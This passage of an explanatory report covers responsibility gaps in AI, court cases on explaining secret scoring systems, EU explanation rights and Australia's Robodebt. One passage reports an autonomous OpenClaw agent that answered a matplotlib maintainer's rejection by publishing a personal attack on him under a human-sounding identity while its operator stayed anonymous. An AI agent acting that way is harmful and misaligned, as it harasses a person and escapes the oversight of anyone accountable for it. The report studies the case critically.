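If the committee votes separately on accuracy and fairness, the model passes both times and the bank buys it, although two of the three members oppose the purchase. The chair could not have brought about this result alone. We can still criticise the bank, because it has a procedure for weighing reasons and could have used a better one. We can also ask the members why they chose to vote on the two questions separately.

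Holding groups responsible does not close the gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we firmly intuit there should be. On this definition, gaps can also arise with companies and governments, and philosophers have claimed that they do. A bank can answer questions and pay a fine, but it cannot feel guilty, so holding it responsible will not satisfy people who want someone to feel guilty.

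The responsibility gap also cannot be fully reduced to the problem of many hands. Imagine a gardener who builds a watering system that learns from the weather, installs it alone and finds that it has flooded the neighbour's cellar. Only one person was involved, but we can still ask whether the gardener could have foreseen the flood. The involvement of many people makes most real cases harder and may well be the larger problem in practice, but it is not the problem Matthias described.

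### Kiener's lorry driver

Most of these replies are still about blame. Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that we should look instead at who owes an explanation, and that on that view AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few.

Kiener starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. The driver is not to blame, but if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most of us would be appalled. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even if they already know that he was not at fault. He should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he was careful.

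Kiener calls this strict answerability. People are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Unlike strict liability, strict answerability does not oblige a careful person to pay. They must only answer for the harm, and can avoid blame by showing that they took care.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not vanish because we failed to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but could not, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to avoid hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as proof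 of his view.

He then applies the idea to a self-driving car. An engineer, Carol, has designed it to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener assumes that neither person was at fault. He argues that both are still answerable for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved.

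His view does exclude some people. If Carol had only designed a backup system that would have failed in the same way but never came into operation, she would have caused nothing and would owe no answer. But a real car involves testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants, most of whom did contribute and had duties of their own. Kiener concludes that we face a dilemma, because we cannot question them all and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

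He himself allows that someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach that person first. If so, the choice of whom to question is not arbitrary. An institution could also name one respondent in advance, such as the health ministry, and require it to collect answers from everyone else.

A more serious problem is that the answer can contain very little. Kiener says it may be enough for the driver to explain that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. AECL and the Post Office would readily have said the same. The parents can believe the driver because witnesses and the police have looked at what happened. The farmer would also need someone to check the ministry's account, and even an honest account would cover only what the people did, not why the system classified his healthy cells as cancer.

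Kiener must also respond to philosophers who think that blame is still missing. David Shoemaker holds that we are answerable only for what reflects our judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener replies that once we have a fair practice of answering to each other, it is unclear why we would also need to blame people who are not at fault. If their answers reveal a fault, we can still blame them.

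*Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) argues that the dispute over responsibility gaps is largely an old disagreement about how much weight to give the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. P. F. Strawson made these attitudes central to the philosophy of responsibility in 1962. Someone who thinks being responsible means being a proper target of resentment will find a gap in the same case where Kiener finds several people who owe an answer. If Oimann and Tollon are right, better engineering will not settle the dispute.

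### Taking responsibility and welcoming gaps

People might also close a gap by volunteering to be held responsible. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an army's robots do, as a condition of taking the post. This would guarantee that there was somebody to punish. But blame implies wrongdoing, and an officer who used the robots with perfect care did nothing wrong, even if the officer had agreed to be blamed.

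Volunteering to answer makes more sense. David Enoch thinks the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility by declaring it. Kiener has defended a similar power for people involved with AI. Like making a promise, taking responsibility creates a duty to someone by speaking. The farmer would gain the right to an explanation and perhaps an apology. A stranger could not give him these, so only people who helped to build or use the system can take responsibility for it.

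Critics object that volunteering to take responsibility cannot create it out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that the people involved were strictly answerable all along. Volunteering only gives others permission to question the volunteer first, so they don't have to single anyone out unjustly.

Nothing ensures that anyone will volunteer, or will do much after volunteering. Fujitsu accepted a moral obligation to the subpostmasters, yet two years later a parliamentary committee was still urging it to pay. Fujitsu's position was very different from the lorry driver's, because it knew about errors in Horizon, but the case shows that a declaration may achieve little by itself. It would be more reliable to make answering for a system a condition of certain jobs. That is fairer than the bargain Champagne and Tonkens proposed, because it does not commit anyone to accepting blame they do not deserve.

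Danaher argued in 2022 that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, meaning that whatever we do, we wrong someone or give up something of great value. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be haunted by the choice for years. If a machine chose instead, nobody would have to carry that burden, and Danaher thinks this is sometimes a good reason to delegate the choice.

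This is close to what James Whitman thinks the ordeal did for medieval judges, and it has the same weakness. Someone still has to decide what the machine should favour, such as younger patients or those with the best chance of survival. If the hospital treats the result as the machine's choice, the relatives may never learn that people made that decision. The argument also covers few cases. The farmer's diagnosis involved no tragic choice, because a correct answer existed and the system got it wrong.

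### A theorem about humans and AI agents

The debate has mostly turned on examples and intuitions. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove mathematically that accountability becomes impossible once AI agents are independent enough. They model a group of humans and AI agents who influence each other, and ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome among the members. The AI agents can receive shares too. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

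- **Attributability:** only members whose actions made a difference to the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only when the group contains a feedback loop, in which humans and AI agents respond to one another. For example, one AI agent might make a diagnosis, another might recommend a treatment, and a doctor might review the recommendation and send new information back to the first agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent does things its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest score in the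 loop is called *Λ*. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*.

If the loop has *n* members and each can carry at most 1 − *Λ* of the responsibility, their shares can total at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no legitimate division is possible when *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, that limit is about 0.67. If *Λ* is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 and all three together 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. Better audits cannot help unless they also make the agents less independent.

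Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases. The medical loop has a *Λ* of 0.175, well below the limit. A group of trading agents, at 0.621, is just below the limit and would cross it with slightly more independence. In the third case, officials review drafts written by AI systems that do not react to the review, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however independent the systems are. Tests on 3,000 computer-generated groups agreed with the formula, but they checked only that the model was internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured *Λ* in a real organisation.

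The conclusion depends heavily on the axioms, though one of them, non-vacuity, is not needed for the contradiction. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, a view Kiener rejects. If Carol and Dan can each be fully responsible for the crash, their shares do not have to add up to 1 and there is no remainder. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

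The foreseeability bound is even harder to accept. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the axiom assigns them at most a sixth of the responsibility. Since nobody else did anything, the other five sixths would belong to no one, even without any AI or feedback loop. But the shooter is plainly responsible for the whole death. We blame people for the risks they knowingly take, and a small risk does not make them responsible for only a small part of the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their limit by assuming that the chances of foresight add up to at least 1.

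The inference that an agent is hard to predict because it is independent also looks doubtful. Two weather forecasters who have never spoken can each predict that the other will not forecast snow in July. Similarly, a trader may know very well what an independent trading agent usually does.

Even where a legitimate division exists, few people may accept it. In the medical loop, if all three members can foresee the outcome equally well, the suggested formula gives each a third of the responsibility, so two thirds belongs to software. The theorem does show that responsibility cannot always be divided into shares that are each limited by foresight and together account for all of it. That is a good reason to give up one of these three demands, and Kiener had already given up dividing responsibility into shares.

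### Practitioners and an anonymous operator

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 27 interviews with people who work with AI, which the researchers reused from their earlier project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven worked in law, and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. They had six years of experience on average, and the researchers had found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The team combined the interviews with 15 academic papers and sorted the findings into 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable.

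Some interviewees described Matthias's problem almost exactly. One asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning by itself from new data for six months. An engineer said that in ordinary software one can point to the line that caused a fault, but that this is much harder with AI. Others saw no difficulty in assigning responsibility. A computer science professor compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner.

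Interviewees also said that many people who build AI don't know about the existing standards and ethical guidelines or have never had to use them. The team assigned 20 interview passages to this theme and none from the academic papers. Companies that excuse themselves by calling AI inevitable or too complex to govern came up more in the papers (27 passages) than in the interviews (4). These counts don't measure how common each problem is, and one researcher coded all the interviews. Still, ignorance of existing standards is a more ordinary failing than the loss of control that Matthias described, and easier to correct.

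Nguyen and colleagues tested their list of 20 conditions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts and a blog under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. The researchers found 17 of the conditions in this case, though they had deliberately chosen a very autonomous system.

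They say these conditions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", but their own discussion is more moderate. They think clearer roles could solve some of the problems and new laws or incentives could solve many others. Only a few cannot be fixed, chiefly that an AI system cannot feel remorse or be punished. People could still be held to account even though the system itself cannot be.

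The OpenClaw case fits this more moderate reading. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would attack the maintainer, and nobody could reconstruct afterwards why it did. But a person had set it up and left it to act in public without supervision. For that week the maintainer could not ask this person why, because he did not know who it was.

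## The right to be given reasons: courts and scoring systems, 2016 to 2026

People who lose a job, a loan or their freedom partly because of a score usually know whom to question, unlike the maintainer whom an AI agent attacked in February 2026. Over the past decade, some of them have gone to court for an explanation. American courts have considered whether secrecy made the procedure unfair. European law gives people a right to an explanation, although the newest version of that right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

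### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

In February 2013, someone fired a shotgun twice at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) recounts that police soon found the car Eric Loomis was driving, which crashed after a short chase. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

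Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. It used a defendant's criminal file and an interview to give scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

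Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into scores. An expert for the defence testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that the use of the score had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he said he could not check the accuracy of a secret method. He also objected that the COMPAS score was based on what similar people had done and took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all of these arguments without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

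In objecting to the secrecy of COMPAS, Loomis compared himself to a man whom a Florida judge had sentenced to death partly because of a report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect, since Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be mistaken. This met only part of his objection, because checking his answers could not have shown him whether COMPAS gave too much weight to, for example, arrests that never led to a conviction. The secrecy also hampered the court. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the court approved its use as a way of making predictions more accurate without establishing which side was right.

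The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision can score high for violence without ever having been violent. The court therefore ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

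Any report with a COMPAS assessment must now include warnings that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups, and that Northpointe did not develop them for sentencing. It must also include warnings that some studies suggest the scores may be too high for minority offenders, and that nobody had yet checked them on Wisconsin's population. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful, but no way to determine whether a particular minority defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

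Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that her court's lack of understanding of the tool was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

The ruling depended a good deal on the finding that the score had made no difference. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The judge did give Loomis reasons for the sentence, citing the seriousness of the crime and his history under supervision. But Loomis could not find out what, if anything, the score added to these reasons, and if it added nothing, it is hard to see why the judge needed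 it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. A private firm, SAS, calculated these ratings with its own software. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the software compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands.

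If a teacher's pupils progress 3 points less than average, dividing −3 by a standard error of 1.6 gives a score of about −1.9, just above the lowest band, while a standard error of 1.4 gives about −2.1, which is in that band. The difference mattered because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district denied dismissing anyone solely for a low score, but the judge thought its records indicated otherwise.

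The method was a trade secret, and Education Week (2017) pointed out that the district could not see how SAS calculated the scores either. The district also did not check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the software than any teacher and still could not reproduce the results. The district would not promptly correct a single teacher's score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to check one.

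The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court held that this denied them due process. The Houston judge reasoned that the teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. However, this did not entitle the teachers to SAS's software. The judge wrote that when a public agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

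The judge only refused to let the district win this claim without a trial, and the trial never took place. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs. The Houston union's president said the agreement ended the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standard.

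The teachers did better than Loomis, although he had more to lose, partly because the courts saw their scores as mattering more. The Wisconsin court accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, whereas the Houston judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number that defined an ineffective teacher. Loomis could also check the facts about himself, but a teacher's score depended on the results of pupils all over the state. Neither he nor the teachers could check the calculation, but the Wisconsin court was more willing to overlook this.

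Both cases concerned secret systems that Northpointe and SAS could have explained. The Houston ruling would help less against a system that no one could explain. If a teacher had a complete copy of a neural network and all the data, she could rerun it and confirm that SAS had calculated her score correctly, but she still wouldn't know why the score was low.

### Why people need reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations from the institutions that hold power over them, because they need explanations to act on their own behalf. People who know the rules can plan around them, for instance by paying off a debt before applying for a loan. If they are refused, knowing how the rules led to that decision helps them spot and contest a mistake or unfair treatment. Vredenburgh thinks people also need to know what the rules are for, since an official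 can apply a bad rule correctly. John Danaher raised a similar concern about politics when he warned of "algocracy", or rule through algorithms that citizens cannot follow.

The Houston judge protected only the teachers' ability to contest mistakes in their scores. The teachers had also complained that the system was too vague to show them how to earn better ratings, but the judge dismissed this claim because the teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had some general information about how the system worked. Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher whom the system rated ineffective, could therefore hope to check how his score was calculated, but not to learn what he should do differently in class.

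Kevin Baum and three colleagues argued in 2022 that closing the responsibility gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for each decision. She can be blamed for a decision only if she knows enough about it, so she needs an explanation of why the system recommends what it does. They concentrated on cases in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve an application and the model recommends refusing it. Without the model's reasons, she can't tell whether the recommendation reflects something she missed or is a mistake. She therefore can't properly justify a refusal to the applicant if she follows the recommendation, or assess the risk she takes if she overrules it.

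Knowing what information a system uses is sometimes enough to spot a wrong score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the assessment does not consider. If a burglar has become paralysed since the offence and COMPAS has no question about this, an officer can see that the score is probably too high without knowing any of the weights. But knowing the inputs does not help when COMPAS has all the relevant facts and weighs them badly.

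### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think we ask more of machines than of people. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that when we ask officials for their reasons, we expect to hear their beliefs and aims, not what happened in their brains. Even these accounts are often unreliable, because people cannot observe much of their own thinking and tend to invent respectable reasons afterwards. Juries do not give reasons. Zerilli and his colleagues would therefore require the same kind of explanation from a machine and no more. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin was also worried about human judgement, pointing out that decisions about treatment and supervision had often rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice.

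Others think accuracy matters more than explanation. Alex John London, writing in 2019 about medicine, noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked. He thought it was more important to test carefully whether a system is accurate for a particular purpose than to explain how it works. Chesterman accepts this for medicine, where trials can measure the benefit and patients make the important decisions themselves. He rejects it for court judgments, because a judge must assess the individual case and the process is part of what makes the result legitimate. He also thinks opacity makes bad decisions harder to detect and can hide the use of race or gender.

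The argument from accuracy only works if accuracy has been measured, and the evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A study for New York State found it 71% accurate. In 2007, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among California's prisoners. In 2010, David Farabee and colleagues judged the general reoffending score adequate but not the violence score. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of some 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that Black defendants were much more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed this finding.

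The secret method may not have been necessary. Abrahamson cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A court could print such a model on a single page. Where a simple model works this well, decisions can be explained without losing accuracy.

The accuracy of the Houston scores is even harder to establish, because nobody can check whether a teacher was effective the way doctors can eventually check whether a patient had cancer. The district acknowledged that academics were vigorously debating the method.

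Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2021 that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people. One good reason is scale. A harsh loan officer affects the customers of one branch, who can try another, but a mistaken score from a national credit agency affects an applicant at every lender that buys it. Another reason is that machines are easier to test than people.

The comparison with human minds is a good argument against requiring an account of every weight in a network, but a much weaker one against asking which facts counted and what would have changed the result, because we already expect officials to tell us that. European judges have reached a fairly similar position.

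### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

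The preamble mentions an explanation but Article 22 does not, and a preamble does not create rights by itself. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, opinion had shifted towards recognising such a right by the time the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

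Companies could also avoid these duties if one produced the score and another made the decision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was free to ignore the score. If this were right, the lender would have to explain its decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain anything.

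The court disagreed. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the duties under Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender. The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

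The ruling leaves unclear how often a bank must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores clearly does, but a bank that refuses 60 is a less clear case. The American cases involve much the same question. The Wisconsin judges allowed courts to consider a score but not to let it determine the sentence, and the Houston judge did not simply accept the district's assurance that the score was only one factor. In both legal systems, organisations have a reason to exaggerate how much their staff think for themselves, so a court needs to look at how often staff depart from the score.

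### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, identified in the case as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret, but in 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law.

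The agency had told CK only that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, Vienna's city council decided she had already received enough information.

CK went back to court, and the judge asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were treated the same. The agency would also have to supply other scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

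In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complicated.

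They also suggested that a national court might accept a simpler answer, in which the company says how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" mattered for CK because her favourable score did not match the refusal. The agency therefore had to give her the assessment that the phone company had used and explain why it differed from her score. Otherwise a company could satisfy the law by explaining a calculation that had nothing to do with its decision.

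A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access when trade secrets were at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The Houston judge had also wanted to protect trade secrets, but did so by barring the district from dismissing teachers on the basis of a score they could not test. In Europe, a company may keep using a secret score if a public body can examine it for the customer. This lets more companies keep their systems, but the customer has to rely on that body having enough time and expertise to check them.

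### Article 86 and its delay

The SCHUFA ruling does not help an applicant if a bank employee reads the score, studies the applicant's accounts and then makes a genuine decision, because that decision is not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this kind of case. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, and the decision seriously affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

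High-risk systems include ones that assess people's credit, as well as many used in employment, education and law enforcement. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from Europe's main consumer association, argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. The wording of Article 86 does not settle how much detail this would take. A bank could say that the score was one of several elements without saying why it was low. (Article 14 deals separately with human oversight of these systems.)

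Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force and postponed several parts of the Act, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for high-risk systems of the kinds that Article 86 covers will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

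The status of Article 86 before December 2027 is somewhat unclear. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX of the Act, which the EU did not postpone as a whole. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start in December 2027. The most natural reading is that people can make little use of the right until then.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their designs later change significantly, so many older systems may remain exempt. A bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

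The 2026 regulation amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, so it left Article 22 unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a separate bill that would let a company rely on Article 22's exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The GDPR therefore remains the more useful law for CK and for anyone refused by a fully automated system.

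### What a refused phone customer can learn

Suppose a credit agency gives a customer 41 points and the phone company automatically refuses anyone below 50. When the customer asks why, the agency runs the assessment again several times, changing one fact each time:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid bill last year | 56 | Accepted |
| Two more years at the same address | 47 | Refused |
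| Ten years older | 53 | Accepted |

Because the phone company relies heavily on the score, the agency itself owes her an explanation. It must tell her what data it holds about her and what score it gave the phone company, and explain in plain language how it used her payment history, address and age to estimate whether she would pay. It could add that she would have passed without the unpaid bill. If the bill belongs to someone else, she can have the record corrected and apply again.

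The agency does not have to give her its software or a full description of its algorithm. If it wants to withhold the weights, or other customers' data that she might want for comparison, it must let the data protection authority or a court decide whether she needs them.

The agency could tell her about the bill and not mention her age. What it told her would be true and useful, but she would never learn that she might have grounds to complain of age discrimination. Vredenburgh's argument requires both kinds of information, since one helps her get a phone and the other helps her contest how the agency treated her. It would therefore be safer for the authority to choose some of the changes to test, which it can do because the GDPR lets it demand access to the information it needs.

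If the agency's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the agency can still produce this table. It can say what the developer trained the model to predict and how often the predictions are wrong, and the phone company can say who set the limit at 50. But the agency can't say that an unpaid bill lowers the score by 15 points, because the same bill might lower another customer's score by 3 points or 30. It also can't state the principles the model applied if nobody knows them. The agency could write a plausible account afterwards, but that account would not describe the principles "actually applied".

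It is unclear whether the table would satisfy the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that such information could be enough, but its statement that complexity is no excuse might mean that companies may not make such decisions with models they cannot explain. The more lenient reading seems more likely, since the judges expressly left the national court free to accept such information. The customer could still object that the table shows what would have got her accepted but not why the agency thinks people like her are a bad risk.

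She can also use her right under Article 22 to have a person reconsider the refusal. The reviewer might see from her bank statements that she has paid her rent on time for six years, and approve the contract for a reason the company can state. If the model is inscrutable, this could help her more than any explanation of the score. But the reviewer would need enough time to read the statements and the authority to overrule the score, and a company may not want to pay for that over a contract worth 10 euros a month.

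## Automated government: Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People on welfare have only one government to deal with, whereas a phone customer who fails a credit check can try another company. In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands both used automated systems to look for benefit overpayments, and both wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people who had little. The Australian calculation was simple enough to check by hand, but the Dutch system included a model trained on past cases, and officials were not shown the reasons for its scores.

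### Income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only yearly totals. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she was out of work. If the benefit were 550 dollars and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150, she would appear to be entitled to only 125. The department would claim back 425 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,525 dollars in total, although she had received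 the correct amount.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed official data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had steady pay, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, Whiteford explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

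The department wrote to people asking them to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply enough detail, it treated the difference as a debt. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. Officials had previously requested such records from employers. As with Horizon's shortfalls, people had to disprove a figure that had never been established.

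According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people between about July 2015 and November 2019. It collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them, in part by docking their benefits and taking their tax refunds. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had agreed to a payment plan in 2017 when the government took 11,500 dollars from her bank account anyway, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. She could not then afford medical care for her sick daughter. The court also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

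### Four years of avoided rulings

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who could review individual debts, rejected income averaging many times. Most of these decisions were private and settled only the case being reviewed. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body in public, but the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. In November 2019 the department conceded that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful, and the court declared it so without any official having to give evidence about how the scheme came about.

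In 2020 the government wiped all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2021 recipients settled a class action for about 112 million dollars.

The judge who approved that settlement, Bernard Murphy, thought ministers and officials should have known that the method was flawed. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew it was unlawful, according to an ABC News report reposted on the blog North Coast Voices. He also doubted that the claimants could show the government owed them a duty of care, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains, so their negligence claim was weak. The government admitted no liability.

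### The Royal Commission

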